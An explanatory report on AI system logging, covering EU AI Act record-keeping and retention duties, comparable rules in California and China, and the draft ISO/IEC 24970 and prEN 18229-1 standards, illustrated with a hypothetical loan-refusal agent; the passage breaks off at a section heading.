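# Standards for logging AI systems, and who should set and enforce them

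## What an AI log is, and who writes, keeps and reads it

An AI log is a record, made while an AI system runs, of what the system received, did and produced. Engineers read logs to find faults. Auditors, courts and regulators read them to learn what a system did in a particular case, often months later, when the developer may have replaced the model and the data behind the case may have changed. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, a class that includes credit scoring and recruitment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the duty applies to those uses from 2 December 2027. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), two technical standards on logging were still drafts in June 2026. How much a log should hold, who should write the rules and who should check that companies follow them are open questions.

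### A loan application in four entries

Suppose that a bank uses an agent to handle loan applications. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of model calls and tool calls, where a tool is an outside program that the model can put to use. A software firm built this agent around another company's language model. One morning in January 2028 an applicant asks for €12,000. The agent takes in the request, retrieves a credit record, has the model decide, and calls a tool that records the refusal in the bank's loan system. The log might look like this:

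| Entry | Time (UTC) | Source | Event type | Content | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028-01-12 09:14:02 | Application form | Request | Applicant A-2093 asks for €12,000 over 48 months | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2028-01-12 09:14:05 | Credit-record tool | Retrieval | Credit record for A-2093 received; score 571 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2028-01-12 09:14:09 | Language model | Decision | Refuse: score below 600 | 4.1 |
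| 4 | 2028-01-12 09:14:10 | Loan-system tool | Tool call | Refusal of A-2093 recorded | 4.1 |

Each row is a log entry, the basic unit of a log. Engineers often call a single entry a "log" too. *Logs*, part of the documentation for OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for recording what software does, describes a log as "a timestamped text record". The standards drafts use separate terms for the log and its entries, which is clearer. One of these drafts is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, circulated in Europe as *Artificial intelligence* by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). Its typical entry has a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the content and sometimes a severity level.

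Besides the typical parts on that list, the loan log needs the model version, because the software firm can swap the model between applications. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with a question about whether the log can capture each call to somebody else's AI component, with an identifier or version number.

A log entry records an event. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event as a change of state or of circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. If the credit bureau never replies, the missing reply is an event, and it may explain everything that follows. Software that writes an entry only when a message arrives will miss it. Somebody has to decide in advance that a reply is due within, say, ten seconds, and have the system make an entry if none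 arrives by then.

In a working bank, the four rows in the table would be scattered among thousands of others, and, as OpenTelemetry engineers point out, one cannot tell from a single event how it relates to the rest. A trace solves this by linking the log entries of one agent run, from the first request to the last action. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes the usual mechanism. Every step carries the same trace identifier, and every step except the first also carries the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. With those two fields, a program can find the entries for one applicant's run and reconstruct their order and branches, even when they come from different companies' machines.

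### Documentation and monitoring

People often use "logging" loosely for two neighbouring activities. One is technical documentation, a description of the system that the supplier prepares before release. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's text of *Article 11* of the AI Act requires this description before the system reaches the market, and requires the supplier to keep it up to date afterwards. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including the system's purpose, design choices, training data, tests and human oversight arrangements. It must also include signed and dated test logs, but those cover the testing and not the system's working life. For the loan agent, the documentation would give the rule that a score below 600 means refusal, while the log would show whether the agent applied that rule on 12 January. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish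 a configuration, which can show what an agent could do, from the record of a run, which is the only thing that shows what it did.

A reader of the log still needs the documentation. The ISO draft that CEN circulated requires suppliers to document how they chose which events to log and what the system does when the memory for logs fills up. Without that explanation, a reader who finds an entry missing can't tell whether nothing happened, the system wasn't set up to record that kind of event, or the logging failed.

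Monitoring means watching the system while it runs, by eye or with automated tools, to notice unusual behavior. A monitor at the bank might raise an alarm when the agent refuses thirty applicants in a row. It may read the log to do this, and its alarm may itself become a log entry. But a company can also monitor a system without recording anything, or keep logs that nobody reads. The AI Act also uses the term "post-market monitoring" for the supplier's continuing review of how its product performs in use, a slower process that also draws on logs.

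### Who writes and keeps the entries

The loan run probably leaves overlapping logs with different organisations. The agent's software writes the four entries above. The credit bureau's server probably records the lookup, the company that runs the language model may keep a copy of the call, and the bank's loan system keeps a history of changes.

The AI Act calls two of those organisations the provider and the deployer. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the loan case, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had commissioned the agent and put it into service under the bank's name, it would be both.

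*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives voluntary guidance that roughly divides the work of logging. Agent developers should build the systems that capture inputs, tool calls, results and the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should then configure the logging for their own setting and make it tamper-evident, so that later changes to the log can be detected. When agents from several organisations work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the combined log coherent.

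As Zhao and colleagues argue, whether one can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Suppose the bureau sent a score of 671 and a fault in the agent's software changed it to 571. Entry 2 would repeat the mistake, and entries 3 and 4 would follow from it without any visible flaw. Only the bureau's own record could expose the error. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* also covers who may read, search and export the logs. In practice, whoever stores a log largely decides this, and the applicant stores none.

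### The parties and their questions

Seven parties may have reason to read the loan log, and each has a different question.

| Party | In the loan case | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Did the model behave in this run as it did in our tests? |
| Provider | The software firm | Which step went wrong, and do other customers have the same fault? |
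| Deployer | The bank | Did the agent keep to our lending rules, and must someone step in now? |
| Tool supplier | The credit bureau | Did we send the right record for the request we received? |
| Affected person | The applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and how do I get a mistake corrected? |
| Investigator | Whoever examines a complaint or an accident | What happened, in what order, and what caused it? |
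| Regulator | The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale | Was this the version that the provider put on the market, working within its intended purpose? |

The regulator's question comes almost directly from the European draft. For the purposes of the AI Act's logging duty, the draft defines traceability as the ability of an authority or the provider to reconstruct from the logs enough of how the system was functioning to verify those two things. The definition does not mention an applicant with a grievance.

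The four entries are much more useful to some of these readers than to others. The bank can see at once that a score of 571 led to a refusal, as its rule requires. But if the applicant believes her score is low because of an unpaid bill belonging to someone with the same name, the log doesn't help her, because entry 2 records the score but not the items behind it. The software firm could have the agent copy her whole credit record into the entry, but then every engineer who opened the log to trace a fault would also see her debts.

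Other questions cannot be answered for a different reason, which is that the log lacks the relevant facts. One is whether a human could have stopped the refusal. One second passed between entries 3 and 4, which suggests there was little time to intervene, but no entry states whether any loan officer had the authority or the means to do so. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the general point that a log cannot answer a question about human intervention if it records only that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the system permitted it.

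An adequate log lets a stated reader answer a stated question about what the system did. The loan log is adequate for a bank manager who wants to know whether the agent applied the cut-off of 600, but inadequate for the applicant who disputes the score. A company that calls its logs adequate without naming the reader and the question has not made a claim that anyone could test. Researchers have begun to work out formally what such a test requires.

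In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reach a similar view by considering accountability. They write that developers need a detailed record of a run, while auditors need the permissions and the version of the policy in force. An outsider affected by the agent's action may need only that action, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to have the action corrected. Because one trace rarely serves all these readers, they propose a separate view for each, tied to the same action identifier and the same underlying record. Separate views would keep the applicant's debts from an engineer who has no need to read about them, but would not supply the missing credit items, because nobody recorded them.

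Their survey also suggests that designers tend to forget the people who may want to contest an agent's action. Of 63 public papers and documents about agents, 37 clearly described traces for monitoring, and one clearly described a way for people to contest an action. The survey covered only public material, chosen for its technical detail, so these counts are evidence of what developers publish, not of what they have built.

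No one can list beforehand all the questions a log will be used to answer. The introduction to the ISO draft says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that the relevance of an event can change over time. A log that was adequate on the day of the refusal may be inadequate a year later, when a court asks something nobody had anticipated.

### Standards, laws and norms

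If every firm settled these matters alone, an investigator would have to learn a new kind of log for each case. A technical standard is a written specification meant for repeated use, so that many organisations do the same thing in the same way. Under EU law, a specification counts as a standard only if a recognised standardisation body has adopted it and compliance is voluntary (Regulation 1025/2012; European Union, 2024). ISO and IEC are international bodies of this kind, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the European ones. A standard for logs can specify details as small as the format of a timestamp. Its requirements, often worded with "shall", apply only to those who have chosen to follow it. The OpenTelemetry conventions are not a standard under the EU definition, even if engineers call them one, because no recognised body has adopted them.

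Jutterström (2013), drawing on the organisation theorists Brunsson and Jacobsson, sorts rules by whether they are written and whether they bind. Laws are written and binding. Standards are written but formally voluntary, while norms are voluntary, unwritten and often unstated. Hülsse and Kerwer, in *Global Standards in Action*, add that material sanctions back legal rules, while socialisation backs norms, meaning that people learn from those around them how things are done. A norm of use in logging would be a practice that organisations follow and expect of each other, whether or not a law demands it. The categories can overlap. A bank might record the model version in every entry because a standard includes it, because its auditors expect it, and because it fears that a court will one day ask for it. A formally voluntary standard may also not be voluntary in practice, since a large customer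 can write it into a contract and leave its suppliers little choice.

Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, legislators have set only "essential requirements" in EU product law and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Logging is one of ten areas in which the Commission has requested such standards for the AI Act, according to its *General FAQ*. Commission officials attend the committee writing them as observers and do not draft. The Commission checks each finished text against the law before publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

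Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a published harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. If the software firm has built the loan agent's log to a harmonised standard and the market surveillance authority thinks the log records too little, the authority must show that the log falls short of the law. A firm may instead meet the legal requirements in its own way, but then it has no presumption of conformity and must describe its solution in detail in the technical documentation. The presumption is also limited to what the standard covers, so if a harmonised standard on logging left out what an applicant needs to dispute a credit score, conformity with it would not establish that the log was adequate for her.

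## What the laws require to be logged and kept

The EU AI Act leaves much about logging for harmonised standards to specify. Its logging duties are spread across several articles and fall on different organisations, so a bank that reads only the article headed "Record-keeping" will miss most of the duties that apply to it.

### What a high-risk system must be able to record

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. This duty falls on the provider because it concerns the system's design, so in the loan case the software firm must supply an agent that can log. The article doesn't require anybody to keep logging switched on. That requirement has to come from the provider's instructions for use, which deployers must follow under *Article 26*. If the instructions don't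 mention logging, the bank might argue that it may turn logging off to save storage. An authority would probably reply that a system with logging off records nothing automatically, but the wording doesn't make clear who is right.

Article 12 requires traceability that suits the system's intended purpose, but it does not list the events that most systems must record. Logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider with post-market monitoring, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use. In an online edition of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* also gives the legal definition of a substantial modification, which is roughly a change after release that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance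 or changes its intended purpose.

For these purposes, the loan agent's log almost certainly needs the model version, because a new model could be a substantial modification. It also needs the credit score if the bank is to monitor whether the agent applies the cut-off of 600. It is less clear whether the log needs the unpaid bill that may belong to someone else. The bill might become relevant if the bank saw a pattern of mistaken identity that amounted to a risk. For a single applicant, though, the firm could leave out the items behind the score and reasonably argue that it had complied, because helping a person contest a decision is not among the purposes.

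For one class of system the Act does name the contents. Remote biometric identification systems pick out people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Their logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

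Such a log would show which officers confirmed a match and which database the system checked. It might not show why the system found a match, because the list omits the model version, the similarity score and the threshold. Nor could anyone use it to estimate how often the system missed people it should have recognised, because the minimum covers input data only for matches. Privacy is a good reason to leave out the rest, since keeping it would mean storing the face of everyone who walked past the camera.

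Article 26 also requires police who run these searches on recorded material to document each use in the police file and report annually to the authorities. If a court or other competent authority refuses to authorise a search, the police must stop it and delete the personal data linked to it, which presumably includes any matched image in the log.

The Act has no such list for credit scoring. A similar list would have required the log to name any loan officer who checked the refusal, which would at least help establish whether a human could have stopped it.

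### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs their high-risk systems generate for at least six months, and for longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. A provider that deletes all its logs after six months may therefore not have complied. Other laws can change the period, and both articles specifically mention data protection law, which limits how long an organisation may keep personal data.

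A separate rule requires banks to maintain the logs as part of the documentation they keep under EU financial services law, so the bank in the example would find its retention period in that law.

Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. The software firm may hold all the entries if the loan agent runs on its servers, while the bank may hold them all if the agent runs on the bank's machines. The Act does not decide which of them should have control. Articles 19 and 26 also do not require the credit bureau or the company behind the language model to keep anything, because neither is the provider or deployer of the loan agent. This is awkward because only the bureau's own record could show that the agent's software had corrupted a score.

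A contract might close this gap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires a provider to make a written agreement with the suppliers of models, tools and services in its system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The software firm could use this agreement to obtain the bureau's lookup records. The provision doesn't mention logs, however, and it exempts free and open-source tools, except general-purpose models.

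Documentation must be kept far longer than logs. *Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration of conformity available to authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market. This list does not include logs of the system in use. If the firm first sold the loan agent in December 2027, it would have to keep the documentation until December 2037, but it might lawfully delete its log entries for the refusal of 12 January 2028 in July 2028. An authority that looked into the case in 2030 could still read that a score below 600 means refusal, and could read the test logs from before release, but it might find no record of what the agent did in this applicant's case. Article 18 also requires each member state to arrange for the documentation to remain available if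 the provider goes bankrupt, while Article 19 has no such requirement for logs.

*Article 21*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a competent authority access logs under the provider's control by making a reasoned request, for as long as the logs exist. It does not give the applicant access, and it does not cover deployers, who have only a general duty under Article 26 to cooperate with authorities.

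The European Union's amending regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, order a company to keep all data needed to assess compliance, so that the data is not deleted before it is requested. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. The loan agent uses another company's model, so the AI Office could not order the company to keep the agent's log.

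### The deferral to 2027 and 2028

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. The amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

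Recital 40 of the regulation gives the reason for the delay. It cites "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the late establishment of national authorities, and it warns that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. Recitals explain a law and do not bind anyone, but this one implies that companies could not easily work out from the Act alone what they had to build. A firm that designed its own solution to Article 12 would have had no presumption of conformity and, in some countries, no authority to ask. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

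Many systems will escape the duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market at the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, a single unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If the software firm sells its loan agent to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others without meeting the logging requirement. No AI Act logging duty would then cover the refusal in January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

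For an agent, a lot depends on what counts as a significant change. The regulation doesn't state whether a new language model changes the design, even if the agent then decides differently. A firm with no duty to log also has no duty to record the model version with each decision, which is the evidence an authority would want when checking whether anything had changed.

The regulation may also narrow the rules for AI in products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit some AI Act duties, possibly including those in Articles 12, 18, 19 and 21. The Act's logging rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, including the duty to keep logs.

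### A right to an explanation before the logs are due

The deferral did not change the starting date of Article 86, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives as 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision can obtain an explanation from the deployer if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The explanation must be clear and meaningful and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

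Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that for sixteen months people can ask for explanations while the Act does not yet require the logs that could support them. The Article 26 duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also starts only in December 2027, so an applicant may not know she has anything to ask about.

The gap may be narrower in law than the dates suggest, because the right may not yet have much effect. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those deferred to December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have deferred the article too. The bank could also cite the exemption for older systems, which, read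 literally, exempts them from nearly the whole Act, including Article 86. A court would have to decide between these readings of the text.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. If the agent refused the loan with no human involvement, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles the applicant to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The AI Act's right therefore matters most where an official or a loan officer made the decision but relied on the system's output.

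Without a log, the bank could still offer an explanation from its documentation and loan history: the rule refuses anyone below 600, and the applicant scored 571. That might be accurate, but if a software fault had corrupted the score, the bank would be giving the wrong reason for the refusal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that what people learn under Article 86 must enable them to challenge the decision effectively. By that test, the problem won't end in December 2027, because a log designed only for Article 12's purposes may still omit the facts the applicant disputes.

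### Records under other laws and codes

California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep a system's input and output data for four years after the record is made or the employment decision is taken, whichever is later. Workers in California generally have three years to file a discrimination complaint, so the records should outlast that deadline. The regulations do not require the system to generate a log. An employer using the same recruitment tool in Europe and California might have a detailed log in Europe that it could delete after six months, and much less data in California that it must keep for four years.

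Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. "Network operator" covers most companies that run an online service, including AI services. The logs concern the operation and security of the network, and the law doesn't require companies to record how a model reached a decision. Under China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content, a provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request must also keep the related logs for six months.

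Laws and codes for developers of the most advanced models mostly cover documents about the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law doesn't require a log of what the deployed model does. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to keeping earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market. Singapore's framework for agents is also voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to keep logs.

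| Rule | What to keep | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Logs that the system generates | Provider, if it controls them | At least 6 months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Logs that the system generates | Deployer, if it controls them | At least 6 months; banks follow financial services law |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality documentation | Provider | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
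| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Earlier versions of model documentation | Developers that sign | 10 years after the model reaches the market |
| California employment regulations | Data used in or produced by automated decisions | Employer | 4 years |
| California frontier AI law | Unredacted information behind redacted publications | Frontier developer | 5 years |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | Network operator | At least 6 months |
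| China, labelling rules | Logs about content supplied without a visible label | Provider of the AI service | At least 6 months |

The EU and Chinese regimes are less alike than the six-month figure in both rows suggests. A company could satisfy the Chinese network rule by keeping connection records that would do little to help a European authority reconstruct a credit decision.

### Are the rules converging?

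Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in the 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents. They write that regulators and standards bodies in different jurisdictions are converging on a common baseline, which requires audit trails to be automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct an autonomous system's chain of decisions.

The Consensus cites four texts in support of this. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, call for traceability that allows inquiry into a system's outcomes. A framework from a Chinese standards committee, TC260, calls for operators to keep logs of system and user activities. China's national computer emergency response centre recommends a "complete operational log audit mechanism" for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The fourth text is Article 12 of the AI Act, which is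 the only binding legislation of the four, and its logging duty has not started. The Consensus cites no American or Singaporean rules on this point, though it discusses rules from both countries under other headings.

The wording partly supports the claim. All four texts favour records that someone can examine later. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording, but the passages that the Consensus quotes or paraphrases from the other three texts don't mention it.

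The legal requirements are weakest on tamper evidence. Article 12 doesn't mention it, and neither do the quoted passages from the other texts. A lawyer might derive a duty to protect logs from the AI Act's general cybersecurity requirement, but that requirement is chiefly about attacks by outsiders and would not clearly cover a bank that edited its own log after a complaint. The Consensus's examples of tamper evidence come from companies. IBM proposes a cryptographic chain of evidence for each action, and Alibaba Cloud applies tamper-evident logging to the management of agents' identities. Bengio and colleagues give deployers sensible advice, but it isn't evidence that regulators require tamper-evident logs.

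The Chinese recommendation for OpenClaw comes closest to comprehensive logging. The AI Act requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Its only detailed list of what to log is for biometric systems, and those records would not be enough to reconstruct how a system found a match. The rules outside the Consensus's sample are even further from its baseline, since California's two laws require companies to keep data and documents but not an audit trail. Expert advice and company practice are probably moving towards that baseline, but the laws agree on little more than the need to keep some records.

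### Duties on paper and logs in practice

The texts of these laws don't show whether anyone complies with them. In the EU, Article 12 doesn't apply until December 2027, so a supplier that advertises its product as compliant today is predicting how an authority will interpret a few general sentences. China's six-month rule is much older, but its wording doesn't show how many AI companies keep the logs or whether the entries would help an investigator.

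*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists proof of log retention among the things that small and medium-sized deployers are likely to lack. This is an informed warning, but it doesn't measure how many deployers fail to keep logs. To measure that, someone would have to ask a sample of deployers for the log of a particular decision from, say, seven months ago and count how many could produce it.

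## The ISO and European standards for AI system logging

Article 12 of the AI Act lists the purposes of a log, but software firms must work out what to record. Two standards, both unfinished in July 2026, give more detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets general requirements for logging in any AI system and includes a sample data structure. The European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on the ISO text and may eventually give firms that follow it a presumption of conformity with Article 12.

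The public can read only the first part of each draft for free, and must rely on clause headings and other people's summaries for the rest. The German edition of CEN's European draft costs at least €90.50. The free ISO text dates from November 2025, one stage before the final draft. The published standards may differ from these texts, perhaps in ways that matter to firms already building systems to meet the drafts.

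### How the two drafts fit together

The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, notes that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time, but that the European bodies can adopt work from ISO and IEC. Smith explains that ISO and CEN have agreed since 1991, under the Vienna Agreement, to avoid developing parallel standards on the same subject. For logging, ISO supplies most of the technical content and the European draft connects it to the Act.

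The European draft makes this connection partly through normative references, which are documents whose text counts, in part or in full, as requirements of the standard. CEN lists ISO/IEC 24970 as one, along with separate European standards on risk management and quality management, so a firm needs those three documents as well as the logging standard itself. An annex matches the clauses of the European draft to the provisions of the AI Act that they aim to cover. The ISO draft has no such annex.

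ISO's members voted on the November 2025 draft until February 2026, and by June the text had reached the final draft stage. The European draft went out for public enquiry from 28 May until August 2026, so that national standards bodies could collect comments. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed both as under development, although the quality management standard had already been published.

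In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The entry for CEN's logging draft now gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duties begin. The Commission must still check the text before publishing the reference in the Official Journal, so a firm that wants to sell a loan agent in December 2027 will probably have to design its log from a draft.

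### Choosing events under the ISO draft

Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. A firm can ignore every "should" and still claim to conform. CEN's preview of the ISO draft shows how the main provisions divide:

| Matter | What the firm shall do | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of events | Consider risk when deciding which events to detect and log | Set clear objectives, such as safety, auditability or redress for users |
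| Links between entries | Make events traceable to one another, if managing risk requires it and the technology allows it | Record entries so that they remain traceable, interpretable and intact |
| Time | Record times accurately and precisely enough for the type of event | Timestamp entries, use the ISO 8601-1 format and keep entries in the order of events |
| Inputs and outputs | Log those relevant to detecting events, often enough to manage risk | – |
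| Protection | Identify the requirements for integrity and confidentiality, and protect the information | – |

The familiar parts of a log entry (time, source, event code, content and severity) are in a list of what an entry "can" include.

The firm must consider risk when deciding which events the system detects, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it logs. A relevant event can therefore go unrecorded. The firm identifies these risks through its own risk management. If it has considered the danger that the agent retrieves a stranger's credit record, it has a reason to log the name and date of birth used for the lookup. Otherwise, these clauses give it no particular reason to log them.

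The draft also lets the rate of logging vary. A system might record a stream of inputs once a minute in normal operation and once a second during a cyberattack. This saves storage, but the log will be least detailed when nobody suspects a problem.

DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German standards body's contents list for the draft, gives the headings for the triggers that set off an entry. They come from three places:

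- Operation, which covers software errors, outlying inputs, potential attacks, user requests, the outcomes of those requests, and the transmission of user information.
- Automated monitoring, which covers adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift, and logging of model development for audit purposes.
- Human oversight, which has no subheadings.

The loan agent illustrates most of these triggers. An application for €12,000 is a user request, and the refusal is its outcome. A declared monthly income of €4 million is an outlying input, and an application from a company is outside the domain of an agent built for personal loans. Model drift would appear as a gradual change in the agent's decisions or accuracy over months. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an expert summary from a German engineering association, describes the human oversight trigger as interventions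 by users or operators, so a loan officer overruling the agent would require a log entry.

### What an entry contains, and who may read it

Clause 8 of the ISO draft separates required from recommended information, but VDE's summary does not. According to the summary, logs must capture details of errors, including the code, message, severity and system state. They must also capture how the system handled the error: the operation that failed, any retries and fallbacks, whether the system notified a user, and how it recovered. The summary also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities.

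This emphasis on errors would help in some disputes over a loan. Suppose the credit bureau doesn't respond, and the agent tries twice more, then uses last month's score. The log would have to show all of that, and an applicant who had paid off a debt in the meantime would have good grounds for complaint. The list is much less useful when nothing appears to fail. If a fault turns a score of 671 into 571, the agent carries on normally. The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between an observed value and the true one, which includes the altered score, but software can only log the errors it detects.

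It is unclear whether log entries need a timestamp. Under the design clause in CEN's preview, they "should" have one, and the documentation clause refers to timestamps "where used". VDE's summary, however, lists them among the things logs must capture. Making timestamps optional in the final text would be hard to defend, because without them nobody could establish that one second passed between the loan agent's decision and the recorded refusal.

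VDE reports that firms should keep logs long term only where regulatory or legal purposes require it, and that these logs need persistent storage and secure backups. A "governance scheme", a set of officially adopted rules for managing the system, determines who can read, write or delete the logs. Third parties may access them only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee confidentiality, integrity, secure storage and eventual deletion.

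These conditions suit an auditing firm but fit the loan applicant badly, since she would have to promise to look after data about herself. The draft has separate headings on access for "AI users" and "AI providers", but CEN's preview defines an AI user as an organisation or entity that uses AI products or services, which in the loan case is the bank. The applicant appears to be a third party, although the draft mentions redress for users among the objectives that may guide logging.

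The ISO draft is slightly firmer than Article 12 on tampering. It requires the firm to identify its integrity requirements and protect the information, but it lists checking that nobody has altered the log among the processes that logging "can" include. A firm could apparently conform by restricting access to the log, without making it tamper-evident.

### The reasons a provider must write down

The ISO draft is stricter about explanation than about content. Its clause on technical documentation has fourteen items, each of which applies "as applicable". The firm must explain and justify:

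- its criteria for deciding which events are relevant
- its criteria for logging them
- the accuracy and precision of its timestamps
- its limits on memory, storage and processing power
- its limits for the sake of privacy.

It must also specify how the system interacts with human controllers and automated monitoring, recommend how often to monitor and log, and describe its retention policies and the structure of its log data.

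In the loan case, the firm might write that it records the credit score but not the items behind it, because engineers would otherwise see applicants' debts. This may satisfy the clause. An authority could dispute the explanation, which is better than having to guess why the data is missing. But under the AI Act the technical documentation is for authorities, so the applicant would probably never see the explanation.

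The description of data structures also matters because the draft doesn't require a particular structure. The information model is in an annex marked "informative", which in a standard means that nobody has to follow it. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the committee responsible for the text, decided in October 2024 that the document would provide "requirements and guidance on a supporting information model". Two firms could both conform to the standard and produce logs that no single program could read. An investigator would have to learn a new format for each case, but would at least have a specification to learn it from.

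### Traceability levels in the European draft

The ISO and European drafts use "traceability" in different senses. In the ISO draft, it mostly concerns links between events and log entries. The European draft takes a broad definition from the quality management standard, "ability to trace the AI system and its history", and adds a note with a narrower meaning for Article 12. Under that note, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

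A log can pass this test even when the decision was wrong. If the version the firm put on the market contained the fault that altered the score, the log could prove that the agent was working exactly as sold. The note also requires only a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning, and doesn't specify how much is sufficient.

Under the draft, the provider must decide what level of traceability suits the system's intended purpose, and then assess the hazardous situations it has identified against a table. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a potential source of harm. Each characteristic in the table brings additional requirements. The first row in CEN's preview covers irreversible harm. If the harm in any identified situation is irreversible, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and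 attribute it.

This is a better basis for a retention period than a fixed number of months. Discrimination by a loan agent might become visible only after the bank had compared several years of decisions, so the six-month minimum would be too short. A longer period would still have to comply with data protection law, and the bank would need to show why it could not delete the entries earlier or remove the names.

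Applying the row to a single refusal is harder. The draft counts injury to health and interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if the person affected doesn't know about it. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. The firm would therefore have to identify a right at stake, such as protection from discrimination or the right to have personal data corrected, and then decide whether the harm was irreversible. A bank can reverse a refusal a week later, but by then the applicant may have lost a house to another buyer. Two careful firms could reach opposite conclusions and set very different retention periods.

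The draft then groups the events to log, according to CEN's contents list, which also shows a summary table of them:

- events that help to analyse hazardous situations, in two groups, depending on whether they bear on the legal test for a system "presenting a risk" or on other risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- events that may indicate a substantial modification
- events for post-market monitoring
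- events that help the deployer to monitor the system.

These groups closely follow Article 12. The draft has a separate clause for remote biometric identification, which usefully clarifies the Act's requirement to record the period of "each use". That phrase is ambiguous for a camera that runs all day. The draft defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, so a camera that ran from morning to night without a break would have one use to record.

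The draft also has a clause on instructions for use. This clause could be important because Article 12 doesn't require anyone to keep logging switched on. A standard that required providers to tell deployers to leave it on would close that gap.

### The loan agent under both drafts

Taken together, the drafts would settle some of the open questions about the refusal of 12 January 2028 and leave others to the firm.

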